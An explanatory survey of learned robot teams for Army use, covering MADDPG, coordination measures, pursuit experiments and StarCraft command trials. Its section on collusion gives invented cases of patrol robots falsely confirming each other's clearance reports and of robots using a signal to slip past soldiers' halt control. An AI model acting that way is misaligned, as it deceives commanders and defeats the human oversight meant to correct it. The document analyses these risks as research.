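# Learned agents and soldiers as teammates: brittle coordination and emergent collusion

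## How learned teams are trained, and what can go wrong between teammates

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems whose tasks depend on each other during a mission. Armed forces are studying whether the machines could learn their part instead of following rules that engineers wrote. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that raise it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents (robots or programs that observe and act) learn in the same environment, and each one's results depend on what the others do.

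Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), most of them at the US Army's DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory, reviewed RL methods with a particular battle in mind. An enemy's hidden, well-protected, long-range rocket and missile launchers force supply and support units to stay far behind the front, so the forward troops fight cut off from help. Robots and soldiers together would have to find the launchers, suppress them within narrow time windows, and push units through the resulting gap. Meanwhile, launchers move, robots break down, reinforcements arrive, and the objective shifts from finding the enemy to destroying it to pursuing its remaining forces. The Army wants a team that keeps coordinating with soldiers through these changes.

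The review found that no method it covered guarantees performance when the test environment differs in any way from the training environment. Agents typically need retraining when the enemy's behaviour, their own capabilities, the make-up of the team or the objective changes. No one had verified that a policy trained on a ten-hour engagement would still work after days or weeks.

This is a finding from reading the literature, not from a field trial, and "no guarantee" is a weaker claim than "fails". The review's own summary table credits three of its 14 algorithms with coping when the number of agents changes after training. One of them learned with four agents tracking four targets and then ran, in simulation, with a thousand. (More agents doing the same job is a mild change, though, next to a new mission.)

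*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024, revised September 2026) describes newer algorithms that often outperform older ones, but notes that no known multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm is sure to converge on the best joint behaviour when agents see only part of their surroundings. This limit applies even in the training environment. It doesn't tell us how badly current methods perform when conditions change, but it gives us little reason to expect a guarantee of optimal play there.

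The word "coordination" is also ambiguous. In *Multi-Agent Coordination for Strategic Maneuver with a Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier report from the same laboratory, Fernandez, Asher and colleagues (2021) complained that people often use it to mean only that a group scored well. A group can score well even if each agent does something sensible and ignores the others. Fernandez and colleagues note that researchers had already developed ways to measure how far agents' actions depend on each other, to confirm that a team had learned to coordinate. From here on, coordination means that teammates' actions depend on one another in a way that helps the task.

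### The team problem in symbols

Suppose two ground robots and a drone search a walled compound. The drone sees the yard and the roofs, and each robot sees the room it is in. No agent sees the whole situation, which is called partial observation. Each agent has a policy, a learned rule that turns what it has observed into an action. The three agents share one reward, such as a point for each room searched and a penalty for each suspect who escapes.

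Researchers call this a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a notation close to Amato's it is a list of nine things:

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

- I is the set of agents, three in the example.
- S is the set of states the world can be in, including the facts that no agent can see. A distribution b₀ gives the odds of each starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action **a**.
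- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action.
- H is the number of steps in the mission, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

At every step each agent chooses an action from its own history hᵢ, meaning the actions it has taken and the observations it has received so far. The world changes, each agent gets a new observation, and the team gets its reward. A joint policy π = ⟨π₁, …, πₙ⟩ is one policy per agent, and the objective is the joint policy with the highest expected total:

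π* = argmax over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ], for t = 0 to H − 1, starting from b₀

The problem would be much easier if every agent could see the full state, but πᵢ may depend only on hᵢ. The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two actions, two possible observations and four steps, one agent has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies, and a pair of agents has about a billion combinations. A fifth step brings the pair to more than four quintillion. Practical methods look for a good combination without checking every one.

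The Army wants teams that can cope with changes to the elements of this formalism, but training assumes they are fixed. A new mission changes the reward function R, a broken sensor changes an agent's possible observations Ωᵢ or their probabilities O, a lost robot changes the set of agents I, and an enemy who adapts can change the transition probabilities T. A soldier is another member of I, but training does not set the soldier's policy.

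### Why each learner faces a moving target

The simplest way to train a team is to have each agent learn on its own and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This differs from ordinary single-agent learning only because the teammates are also learning, so their behavior changes during training.

Suppose a ground robot learns to wait at the north gate because its partner always enters from the south and drives suspects towards it. Then the partner, following its own rewards, starts entering over the east wall. Waiting at the gate no longer works, even though the first robot and the terrain haven't changed. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) state this formally in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. The probability of the next state, given the present state and one agent's own action, changes whenever another agent's policy changes. This is called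 a non-stationary environment. It undermines the usual convergence argument for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. It also undermines the common practice of relearning from stored experience, because that experience comes from when the partners behaved differently.

A shared reward also makes it hard to work out which agent's actions earned it. Lowe and colleagues tested a task in which a "speaker" sees which landmark a "listener" has to reach. If the speaker sends the correct signal but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is penalized too and becomes less likely to send that signal again. They also consider a toy game in which each of N agents picks one of two actions and the team scores only if all the choices match. Ten agents choosing at random will match about once in 512 tries, so they learn nothing from most of their early attempts.

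### Training together, acting alone

The most common way to train a team of learned agents is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use information about the whole team. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. In Lowe and colleagues' multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), for example, each agent has two neural networks. The actor μᵢ is the policy, which maps the agent's own observation oᵢ to an action. The critic Qᵢ estimates how much reward agent i will collect from that point on, using all agents' actions and some wider information x, which can be just all agents' observations.

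1. Each agent acts in the simulator, choosing aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ) plus some random noise, so that it tries things it would otherwise never try.
2. The program stores what happened: x, all the actions, all the rewards, and the new situation x′. Lowe and colleagues kept up to a million such records.
3. The program draws a random batch of records and computes a target for each critic, y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′). This is the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. The primes on Q and on the actions mark slow-moving copies of the networks, which keep the target from jumping about.
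4. It adjusts each critic to shrink the squared error (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − y)².
5. It adjusts each actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The critic, in effect, tells the actor which way to change its action given what the others did.
6. It moves the slow copies a little towards the current networks, by one per cent in the published experiments, and the loop starts again.
7. When training ends, the critics are no longer needed. Each robot carries only its actor.

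The critic can handle the agents' changing policies because it receives every agent's action as input. Once those actions are known, the odds of the next state don't depend on which policies produced them. In a simulated speaker-and-listener task with three landmarks on a flat plane, listeners trained with MADDPG reached the right landmark 84% of the time, compared with 32% for the best of five other methods.

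MADDPG lets each agent have its own reward, so it also applies to agents that compete with each other. A Dec-POMDP team is the special case where all agents have the same reward, so they can share one critic. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes MADDPG as no longer widely used, though its successors make extensive use of the centralised critic.

For the Army, the problem is that the robot goes into the field with an actor trained for one particular team. The critic used information from that whole team during training, and each actor learned actions that were good given what its training partners tended to do. Plain MADDPG has no step that revises the actor when a partner changes. Asher and colleagues also point out that the critic's input grows with every extra agent and that the method doesn't scale well beyond about a dozen, while they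 had more than forty dissimilar agents in mind. Replacing or adding an agent may mean training again.

### Miscoordination, brittleness and collusion

The best-known classification of what can go wrong between agents is that of Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. It asks whether we want the agents to cooperate, and how far their objectives agree. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ, with a result that could have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that we did not want. Hammond and colleagues then list seven conditions that can bring these about:

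- information that some agents have and others lack
- network effects
- selection pressures in training and use
- destabilising dynamics
- weak commitment and trust
- goals or abilities that emerge only in the group
- security holes between agents

Of Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes, conflict matters less inside a unit with one commander and one reward, though it might matter more between allied forces with different priorities. Miscoordination and collusion matter a good deal, and so does brittleness, which is not one of the three.

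**Miscoordination** can occur when teammates follow different plans that are equally good. Suppose two robots have to watch the two exits of a building. Sending robot A north and robot B south works perfectly, and so does the reverse. Each robot has correctly learned that either exit can be worth taking, but if both go north, a suspect can leave by the south door. Amato describes the same problem mathematically. When several joint policies are equally good, each agent's own value estimates can be exactly right and still not indicate which policy its partner is following.

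Teammates can coordinate through a convention, a shared way of acting or signalling that works only because both partners follow it, like driving on the right. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on what happens when conventions clash. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model long since superseded, on different rules for letting an emergency vehicle through. One learned to pull right, as in the United States, and the other to pull left, as in the experiment's version of Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Because the experimenters built in the clash, the results show how much damage a mismatch can do, but not how often one would arise. The experiment also used language-model agents in simulation, not RL policies or vehicles.

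**Brittle teamwork** works under training conditions but fails when partners, opponents, equipment or goals change. Suppose three robots have learned to trap a vehicle by closing three roads in a fixed order. If one throws a track and an equally capable replacement closes the roads in a different order, the trap leaves a gap. This failure is also miscoordination, but a brittle team can stay coordinated while carrying out a plan that the new situation has made useless. Miscoordination refers to how the agents' actions failed to fit together, while brittleness refers to what change exposed the weakness. Hammond and colleagues put failures from incompetence or vulnerability under their risk factors, and list distributional shift (conditions in use that differ from those in training) among the destabilising dynamics.

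The evidence that learned teams are prone to this is fairly broad. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, which covers agents that must cooperate with strangers, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) report that MARL teams often achieve good joint performance by sacrificing performance with teammates they have not met. They add that joint training with people is often impossible. This is a problem for the Army, because soldiers in a mixed team would then be teammates the agents have not met.

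In 2017, Lowe and colleagues found a related weakness in agents that overfitted to their opponents. To reduce it, they trained two or three versions of each policy and picked one at random for each episode. The resulting agents did better in competition than single-policy agents. But to speed up training, all the agents on one side used matching versions in each episode. The agents therefore faced varied opponents but never worked with a teammate from a different version, so the result is little evidence of how they would do with unfamiliar partners.

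**Collusion.** A commander wants a district patrolled, so the designers reward two patrol robots for every street that one reports clear and the other confirms. One street is slow and dangerous to patrol. Over many training runs, the robots learn to confirm each other's reports of that street without either going there. Nobody programmed them to do this. Each robot's report depends on the other's, and together the reports defeat the purpose of the patrol.

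The example is invented, but it shows how a team with a single shared reward can collude. The robots are maximising R, but R differs from what the commander wants. Hammond and colleagues explicitly note that agents whose interests agree can still collude if they are "jointly misaligned". They also say that most work on AI collusion so far is either speculative or confined to simple settings, and the clearest experiments study pricing rather than patrols.

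Miscoordination and collusion should be kept apart mainly because their remedies differ. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, calls miscoordination a proper failure because the agents miss their own objective; common standards and better error handling can help. The proposal argues that collusion follows from agents successfully pursuing what they value, and that it will appear under some conditions whatever safety training they have had. That last claim seems too strong for a learned military team, whose designers can at least change the reward and train again, but the contrast between the two failures holds. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and modelling each other, while greater capability may make collusion worse.

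### When a convention shuts out a soldier

Suppose the two search robots have learned that a quarter-turn in a doorway means "I'm taking the left side". Nobody designed the signal, but it works very well. Then a soldier joins them, misses the signal, and steps into a robot's path. This can look like collusion, because the robots share a private code and the soldier bears the consequences.

The signal isn't collusion yet. It arose because it helped with the task the commander set, and it leaves the soldier out only because no soldier took part in the training runs. If the soldier learned the signal, the team would do better by everyone's standards, including the reward the robots were trained on. By contrast, if the patrol robots explained their habit to the commander, that would not improve the patrol and would only expose what was wrong with it.

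The aim that coordination serves is a better test of collusion than whether a soldier can read it. Hammond and colleagues observe that collusion generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, which gives some reason to count a code that a soldier can't read. But they also note how hard it is to ascribe intent to simpler systems, and robots can use an unreadable code without hiding anything. The quarter-turn would be collusion if soldiers could halt a robot, the team lost points for every halt, and the robots came to use the turn to slip past before a soldier could react. The movement would be identical, but the reward would now favour it *because* it defeats the soldier's control. An investigator couldn't tell the two cases apart from footage of the doorway alone, and would need to know what the robots were rewarded for and how they behave when the soldier's role changes.

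The first case is dangerous even without the label. Studies of people playing card games with learned partners are directly relevant to it, because agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop conventions of this kind.

### Learned policies, language-model agents and scripts

Three quite different kinds of machine can fill a place in such a team, and evidence about one doesn't automatically carry over to another.

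An RL policy trained with a method like MADDPG is narrow. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, it was a network with two layers of 64 units that learned everything it did from reward in one simulated world. Because its signals also get their meaning from training, teammates may develop private conventions. The policy has no general knowledge to fall back on with an unfamiliar partner, so its coordination may be brittle.

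A language-model agent is a program built around a large model that learned from a great deal of text. It takes instructions in words, and can plan and use software tools. Its training often involves RL too, so the boundary with RL agents is not sharp. Hammond and colleagues mention Palantir, which has built military planning tools on such models. These agents can talk to a stranger, human or machine, which makes coordination easier, but they still have to notice that something needs agreeing on, and a split-second decision may leave no time to talk. They also bring conventions from their training data, as the emergency-vehicle experiment showed.

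Scripted automation, such as much conventional air-defence software, follows rules that engineers wrote. It does not learn, so it can't acquire a private code through training. It can still be brittle when events occur that the engineers didn't foresee, or when operators misread what it is doing. It can also produce behaviour that nobody specified. Hammond and colleagues recall two simple pricing bots on Amazon in 2011 that kept reacting to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. This served no one's aim, so it was emergent behaviour but not collusion in the sense used here.

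## The US Army's pursuit experiments: high scores without measurable coordination

Several of the Army Research Laboratory's studies of learned teams use a simulated chase, in which a few pursuers ("predators" in the papers) try to touch an evader ("prey") inside a flat, walled arena. Researchers have used versions of this task to study cooperation since 1985, when four pursuers had to surround one evader on a grid. In *Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios*, Asher, Zaroukian and Barton (2018) proposed applying it to military problems such as acquiring a moving target. The Army experiments described here all took place in simulation and pitted learned policies and hand-written rules against each other. They involved no robots, soldiers or language models.

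### Three kinds of pursuer

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, set three identical pursuers against one evader that could accelerate 33% harder and had a 25% higher top speed. A pursuer on its own would find such an evader extremely hard to catch. Whenever any pursuer touched the evader, all three received the same reward and the evader received a penalty. The evader always learned with MADDPG, the method that trains each agent's actor with a critic that sees the whole team. The pursuers came in three types:

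- **Chasers** accelerated as hard as they could straight at the evader. Their rule ignored teammates, so they could not coordinate.
- **Spring** pursuers also headed for the evader, but simulated springs tied each one's position and velocity to the others'. The springs forced them to coordinate.
- **MADDPG** pursuers learned their policies from the shared reward.

Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 time steps for each type. Barton and colleagues then switched learning off and recorded ten episodes of 2,000 steps for each type. The mean reward per episode was 1.85 for the Chasers, 4.29 for the Spring pursuers and 13.70 for the MADDPG pursuers.

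The scale of these numbers isn't quite clear. Barton and colleagues describe them as log-scaled, but also write that the MADDPG pursuers earned roughly an order of magnitude more reward. That fits if the numbers are not logarithms, since 13.70 is 7.4 times 1.85. If they were natural logarithms, the learned team would have earned about 140,000 times as much as the Chasers. The learned team comes first either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

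The three teams also faced different evaders, because each evader learned against its own pursuers. The evader training against Chasers had 100,000 episodes to learn their fixed rule, while the MADDPG pursuers kept changing as their evader learned. The scores therefore partly reflect how well each evader had learned.

### Looking for one pursuer's influence in another's track

To find out whether the learned pursuers had coordinated, Barton and colleagues borrowed a technique from ecology called convergent cross mapping. Sugihara and colleagues had introduced it in 2012 to detect whether one changing quantity influences another. It works backwards from what you might expect. If pursuer A influences pursuer B, then B's track contains traces of what A did, so an analyst can use B's movements to reconstruct A's. In its standard form, the procedure is:

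1. Record the positions of A and B at every time step.
2. Describe B at each moment t by its current position and a few earlier ones, (b(t), b(t − τ), b(t − 2τ), …), where τ is a fixed delay. Each moment becomes a point in a space with many dimensions.
3. Pick a moment and find the nearest points to it in that space. These are the other moments when B's recent history looked most similar.
4. Look up where A was at those moments, and average the positions, with more weight on the closest matches. The result is an estimate of where A is at the chosen moment.
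5. Repeat this for many moments and score how well the estimates match A's real positions.
6. Do it all again with longer stretches of the record. If A really influences B, more data gives better estimates, so the score climbs towards a ceiling. This is the "convergence" in the name.
7. Swap A and B to test for influence in the other direction.

The technique can mislead when something else influences both tracks. All the pursuers follow the same evader, so their tracks would be related even if each ignored its teammates. Barton and colleagues therefore took over one pursuer during testing and made it move like a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which swings irregularly and does not pursue anything. If the other pursuers' tracks contained traces of its movements, the evader could not be the common cause. The pendulum pursuer might still affect its teammates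 indirectly by making the evader swerve, but the results for the Chasers suggest that this effect was small.

Barton and colleagues found a strong influence among the Spring pursuers and none that they could distinguish from zero among the Chasers. So the technique detected coordination only where the experimenters had built it in. The MADDPG pursuers looked much like the Chasers. Their score may have been slightly higher, but Barton and colleagues considered the effect too weak to support a strong conclusion.

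This is good evidence that a team can score well without showing much coordination on a direct measure, but weaker evidence that the learned team had no coordination at all. The springs pull at every time step, and a technique that detects a constant pull might miss pursuers that respond to each other only occasionally, such as when two of them are about to cover the same corner. Also, the MADDPG pursuers didn't train with a teammate that swings about and ignores the evader, so their policies may have responded to ordinary teammates but not to this one. In that case, the pendulum would have disrupted the coordination that Barton and colleagues were looking for.

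Designers could try rewarding coordination directly if it doesn't reliably come with a high score. *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (Barton, Waytowich and Asher, 2018) proposed adding the cross-mapping score to training, either as a second reward or as a term in the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises. Designers would set a target level of coordination. Agents might do the task at a partner's expense if the target were too low, or keep reacting to each other's movements and neglect the evader if it were too high. Barton and colleagues had soldiers in mind as well as robots, because an agent that finds people too hard to model may settle on a policy that depends on them as little as possible. The paper is a research proposal and reports no results from such training.

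### Later tests that found interdependence

Later work from the same laboratory reached a different conclusion. *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) describes a test that the group had already used in two studies of agents trained with MADDPG. The first, led by Asher in 2019, used the chase with three pursuers and one evader. In the second, led by Fernandez in 2021, two reconnaissance agents tried to enter a gun turret's zone before the turret could hit them.

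The test gives an agent a false position for a teammate and checks whether the agent moves differently. At each time step, the researchers take the agent's real observation, shift the teammate's position horizontally, vertically or both, and feed the result into the trained network. Everything else stays the same, including the evader's position. The researchers base the shift sizes on the distances between agents in normal play and discard any shift that would put the teammate outside the arena. In the chase, each pursuer has two teammates, so five shift sizes and three directions give 30 altered observations per pursuer at every time step.

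They then compute how much the agent's velocity changes, separately for the horizontal and vertical parts:

change = 100 × (v − v′) / v

Here v is the velocity after the true observation and v′ is the velocity after the false one. The researchers average the two parts and summarise the result over all time steps. A Chaser would score zero because its rule doesn't use teammates' positions, but the learned agents had nonzero scores. *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2022) cites both studies as evidence that teammates significantly influence each other's actions.

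One possible reason this test found interdependence when convergent cross mapping found so little is that the false-position test examines single decisions. A slight change of direction at one time step might hardly show in a track of 2,000 steps that mostly follows the evader. Another is that the false positions keep the teammate inside the arena and use distances from normal play, whereas the pendulum pursuer behaved unlike any training partner. Both results could be right if learned pursuers respond to ordinary teammates, but only weakly.

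The false-position test may also detect interdependence too easily. A neural network that receives a teammate's position as an input will usually react to it at least a little, even before training, so a score above zero is weak evidence of interdependence. Running the test on an untrained network would provide a baseline. Percentages can also exaggerate the effect when the original velocity is small. An increase from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as a 200% change, while the same increase from 1.00 to 1.02 counts as only 2%. Zaroukian and colleagues remove outliers for this reason. But averaging can hide real reactions, since a 50% increase in one direction and a 50% decrease in the other cancel out.

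A large reaction to a teammate does not necessarily help the team. Two pursuers that swerve to avoid bumping into each other would score well on the test even if they never trapped their target. Zaroukian and colleagues left the question of how their test correlates with other measures of coordination to future work, so the test does not settle the disagreement with the 2018 result.

### Division of labour between pursuers

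Fernandez, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Heterogeneous Strategies from Homogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for teamwork in another way, using two pursuit teams that had learned separately under the same conditions. In each team, they copied one pursuer's policy to all three pursuers and ran 1,000 episodes, then did the same with each of the other two policies. Every team of copies touched the evader less often than the original trio, and the teams of copies performed differently from each other. Fernandez and colleagues infer that each pursuer had learned a different strategy that benefited the team.

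This suggests a division of labour, but pursuers can divide the work without responding to each other during the chase. Suppose one pursuer has learned to cover the left of the arena and another the right. If every pursuer is given the policy for the left, the right side is open and the score drops. But neither of the original pursuers needs to react to the other, so convergent cross mapping would find little influence between them. This would reconcile the copying experiment with the 2018 result, though nobody has shown that the pursuers divided the arena this way.

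Fernandez and colleagues did not mix pursuers from the two separately trained teams. Doing so would test brittle teamwork better than using three copies of one policy, because it would pair each pursuer with competent teammates it had not trained with. Three copies of one policy may all try to do the same job.

A study from outside the Army, *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026), tested more directly whether pursuers do better by hunting together. Two learned pursuers hunted two learned evaders on small grids. To measure what each pursuer contributed on its own, Atif and Atif replaced its partner with one that moved at random. They counted a pair as coordinated only if it captured more than these separate contributions would predict and also caught evaders together or flanked them more often than random pursuers did.

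On a 5×5 grid, the trained pursuers caught evaders together more often than random pursuers did in 20 of 24 combinations of learning methods, speeds and stamina limits. But they mostly approached from the same side, and the pair achieved more than the sum of its members' separate contributions in only two combinations. Both gains disappeared when the agents stopped making occasional random moves. On an 8×8 grid, no combination showed coordination. Atif and Atif describe the pursuers as having "ganged up without coordination", and point out that two pursuers each chasing the nearest evader would produce the same pattern.

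They also measured how much one pursuer's move reveals about the other's, and found that this can produce false positives. On the larger grid, some pursuers broke ties between equally good moves by taking the first on a list, which was a move to the right. This shared habit raised the measure in all 12 comparisons, although the pursuers never coordinated. Both Army tests are partly protected from this problem because they interfere with one agent (or its apparent position) and measure the response in another.

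These findings lend some support to the 2018 conclusion, but the experiment was quite different. Its agents stored their learned values in tables instead of neural networks, and a single pursuer could capture an evader, so the task did not require teamwork. The findings also cast doubt on the idea that a faster evader will force pursuers to cooperate, because the pursuers caught evaders together least often when the evaders were faster. Asher, Zaroukian and Barton had expected a shift from competition to collaboration as the evader's speed rose, and Atif and Atif had predicted something similar.

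### An evader meets unfamiliar pursuers

In 2022, Sharma and colleagues changed the opponents instead of the teammates. They trained three pursuers and an evader together with MADDPG for 100,000 episodes. They then stopped training and ran the evader's policy against five pursuer teams, for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. One team was the trio that had trained with the evader. The other four consisted of Chasers and Interceptors, which follow a rule to aim ahead of the evader.

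Fernandez and colleagues give the geometry for their own Interceptors. If both sides keep to a straight line and a constant speed, they arrive at the same point together when

sin θ = (V_E / V_P) sin φ

V_E and V_P are the speeds of the evader and the pursuer. The angle φ lies between the evader's heading and the direction from the evader to the pursuer, and θ is how far the pursuer should aim to one side of the evader's present position. In this version of the chase, the evader's top speed was 30% higher than the pursuer's. When both move at full speed, a lone pursuer can intercept the evader only if φ is below about 50 degrees. Otherwise, the Interceptor aims to get as close as it can. Because of this limit on a lone pursuer, it seems natural to expect that the pursuers must cooperate.

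The number of collisions with the evader varied enormously between Sharma and colleagues' five teams:

| Pursuer team | Collisions in 1,000 episodes | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Chasers | 144 | 0.14 |
| 2 Chasers and 1 Interceptor | 907 | 0.91 |
| 1 Chaser and 2 Interceptors | 1,109 | 1.11 |
| 3 Interceptors | 1,377 | 1.38 |
| 3 pursuers trained with the evader | 99,700 | 99.70 |

The evader also moved differently depending on which team pursued it. It circled widely against the pursuers it had trained with, at an average radius between 0.75 and 0.85 in an arena that runs from −1 to 1. It made tighter circles against all four scripted teams, with a radius between 0.50 and 0.55, and these fell into two distinct patterns. The differences were regular enough that ten standard classification algorithms each identified the pursuing team from the evader's past positions at least 96%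 of the time.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that a learned policy can contain effective behaviour that doesn't appear until conditions differ from training. Someone who had watched this evader only against its training opponents would not have seen the tighter circles, which is a problem for anyone who has to approve such a policy. They also suggest that the policy contains several strategies for different adversaries, but this is less certain. A single tendency, such as keeping away from both the walls and the nearest pursuer, might produce different circles when the pursuers move differently. They trained only one set of agents, so we can't tell from this result how common such hidden behaviour is.

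The evader performed well against opponents it had never faced, so it was not brittle. But it is unclear how much its training helped, because it had a physical advantage over its pursuers and the experiment had no simple scripted evader for comparison.

The learned pursuers scored 99,700 collisions and three Interceptors scored 1,377, but this gap doesn't show that teamwork failed. The Chasers and Interceptors follow rules that ignore teammates, so they had no teamwork that could fail. The learned pursuers kept their usual teammates and faced their usual evader, so the experiment didn't test how they would cope with a change. Coordination may explain part of their 72-fold lead, and Sharma and colleagues thought MADDPG was likely to produce it. But they didn't measure coordination in this experiment, and the learned pursuers had also had 100,000 episodes to learn this evader's habits.

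The scripted teams show how much a team can gain without coordination. Three Interceptors hit the evader nearly ten times as often as three Chasers, only because each Interceptor aimed ahead of it. Barton and colleagues described an advantage of about the same size for their MADDPG pursuers in 2018. A learned pursuer that had learned to aim ahead could therefore beat the Chasers comfortably without help from its teammates.

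### From four particles to a battlefield

A very simple simulation can show that a high score doesn't prove coordination, because one counterexample is enough. But we can't use it to estimate how often learned teams in the field would lack coordination, or how badly they would do as a result.

In Fernandez and colleagues' version of the chase, every pursuer received the positions of its teammates and the evader at every time step, along with the evader's velocity. No pursuer had to search for the target, report a sighting or decide whether to trust a teammate's report, whereas a team looking for hidden missile launchers would have to do all three. The learned pursuers may have coordinated so little because they had little need to. Agents with poorer information might learn to rely on each other more, but they would also have more ways to fail.

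In their 2018 paper, Asher and colleagues discussed many possible additions, including obstacles, limited sight, three-dimensional terrain, decoys and hidden explosives that remove an agent from the mission. Others have since tried some of these. *Multi-Target Pursuit by a Decentralized Heterogeneous UAV Swarm* (2023) applies MADDPG to drones that chase several faster evaders among randomly placed obstacles. The evaders also learn, and the drones pass target locations to their neighbours over a network. This is closer to a military pursuit, but it still uses the same family of particle simulations as the Army did, with drones represented as points moving in two dimensions.

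Making the arena larger can also change the results. When Atif and Atif enlarged their grid from 5×5 to 8×8, the number of possible arrangements of the four agents rose from about 280,000 to 11.3 million. With 200,000 training episodes on each grid, the pursuers visited nearly all the arrangements on the small grid but only about half on the large one. When the evaders were faster and no agent tired, pursuers that chose their moves jointly cut the capture time by 42% on the small grid, but this benefit disappeared on the large one. Neural networks can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones, so they may cope better than tables do. But a battlefield has far more possible situations than either grid, and results from a small arena may not hold there.

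Team size is another difference. Douglas observes in *Scalable Strategies for Cooperative and Competitive Multi-Agent Systems* that existing studies look at either tactical coordination in small teams or behaviors like flocking in large swarms of identical agents. The Army envisions teams of more than forty dissimilar agents, which fall between the two.

Some learned teams have already been tested outside the simulator. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes contests between teams of real uncrewed boats, using both behaviour-based methods and deep reinforcement learning. Researchers could apply the Army's tests to boats like these without much trouble. The false-position test needs only the trained network and a log of its observations. Convergent cross mapping would need long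 position records and one boat steered back and forth like a pendulum.

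## Learned units and commanders in StarCraft battle simulations

StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which players build armies, scout a map and try to destroy each other. Compared with a chase between four particles, it has different kinds of units, terrain, an enemy that shoots back, and a "fog of war" that hides anything friendly units can't see. Computer scientists have used it to study teams in which every unit has its own policy, while the US Army Research Laboratory has mostly used it to train a single policy that commands a whole force. Nearly all the results in this section concern learned policies in simulation, and none of the experiments teamed soldiers with learned agents.

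The Army became interested in learning systems out of frustration with older planning software. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, complain that engineers had to describe each military problem by hand and revise the description whenever a new weapon or tactic appeared. They hoped that a system could learn from simulated battles instead. Such learning requires a simulator that runs faster than real time, can run in many copies at once, and accepts orders from a program. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, report that they found no military simulator that met all their needs. StarCraft II came with a map editor and a programming interface for learning agents, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had already learned to play the full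 game at the highest competitive level.

### An artificial commander

Military experts at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote the Tiger Claw scenario, in which a Blue task force has to cross a dry riverbed, destroy a Red force and seize Objective Lion. Narayanan and colleagues call the battle brigade-scale. *COA-GPT* (2024) later listed 16 Blue units: nine armour, three mechanised infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance.

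The researchers turned the game's science-fiction units into rough equivalents of real military units. They took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the operation order, but estimated damage and health, aiming for a balanced fight. Most game units have only one weapon, whereas a real company has many.

At each step, the learned commander receives 20 small images of the map and the current view, plus 13 other features. Its output is an order, such as select, move, attack or patrol, with coordinates where the order needs them. The reward has four terms:

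- +10 when Blue crosses the riverbed
- −10 when Blue retreats back over it
- +10 when Blue destroys a Red unit
- −10 when Blue loses a unit

Under these rules, losing three units to destroy four earns the same 10 points as destroying one unit without loss. Goecks and colleagues worried about this willingness to sacrifice units and found the penalty for losses hard to balance against the other goals. None of the four terms rewards seizing Objective Lion. Narayanan and colleagues planned to add rewards based on the commander's stated intent, which would also encourage units to stay together and attack the objective as teams.

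One network gives all of Blue's orders. The researchers removed the units' own initiative, so they neither attack nor defend themselves until the network orders them to. The units have no policies of their own and never have to guess what a teammate will do, though the force may look well coordinated on the screen. The experiment therefore tests learned command and provides little evidence about teamwork between learned agents.

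Twenty copies of the commander gathered experience in parallel over 8,000 battles against a built-in opponent that follows handwritten rules. In 100 test battles, the commander scored slightly higher and lost fewer Blue units than the human baseline, which was one person playing ten battles. Goecks and colleagues say in their introduction that such systems can "significantly outperform" human and doctrine-based baselines, but that is too strong a claim for the human comparison.

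The part about doctrine has better support. The laboratory also built the Tiger Claw scenario in OpSim, a military planning simulator, and compared a second learned commander with rules that military experts had written from doctrine. Over 100 runs, the learned commander reduced average Blue losses from about 4 to 0.4 and raised average Red losses from 5.4 to 8.4. It sent only its tanks and fighting infantry to engage and kept vulnerable units out of contact. The difference is large and the tactic makes sense, but the learned commander had practised this one scenario in 212,000 simulated battles, and the comparison doesn't show how either commander would do on other terrain.

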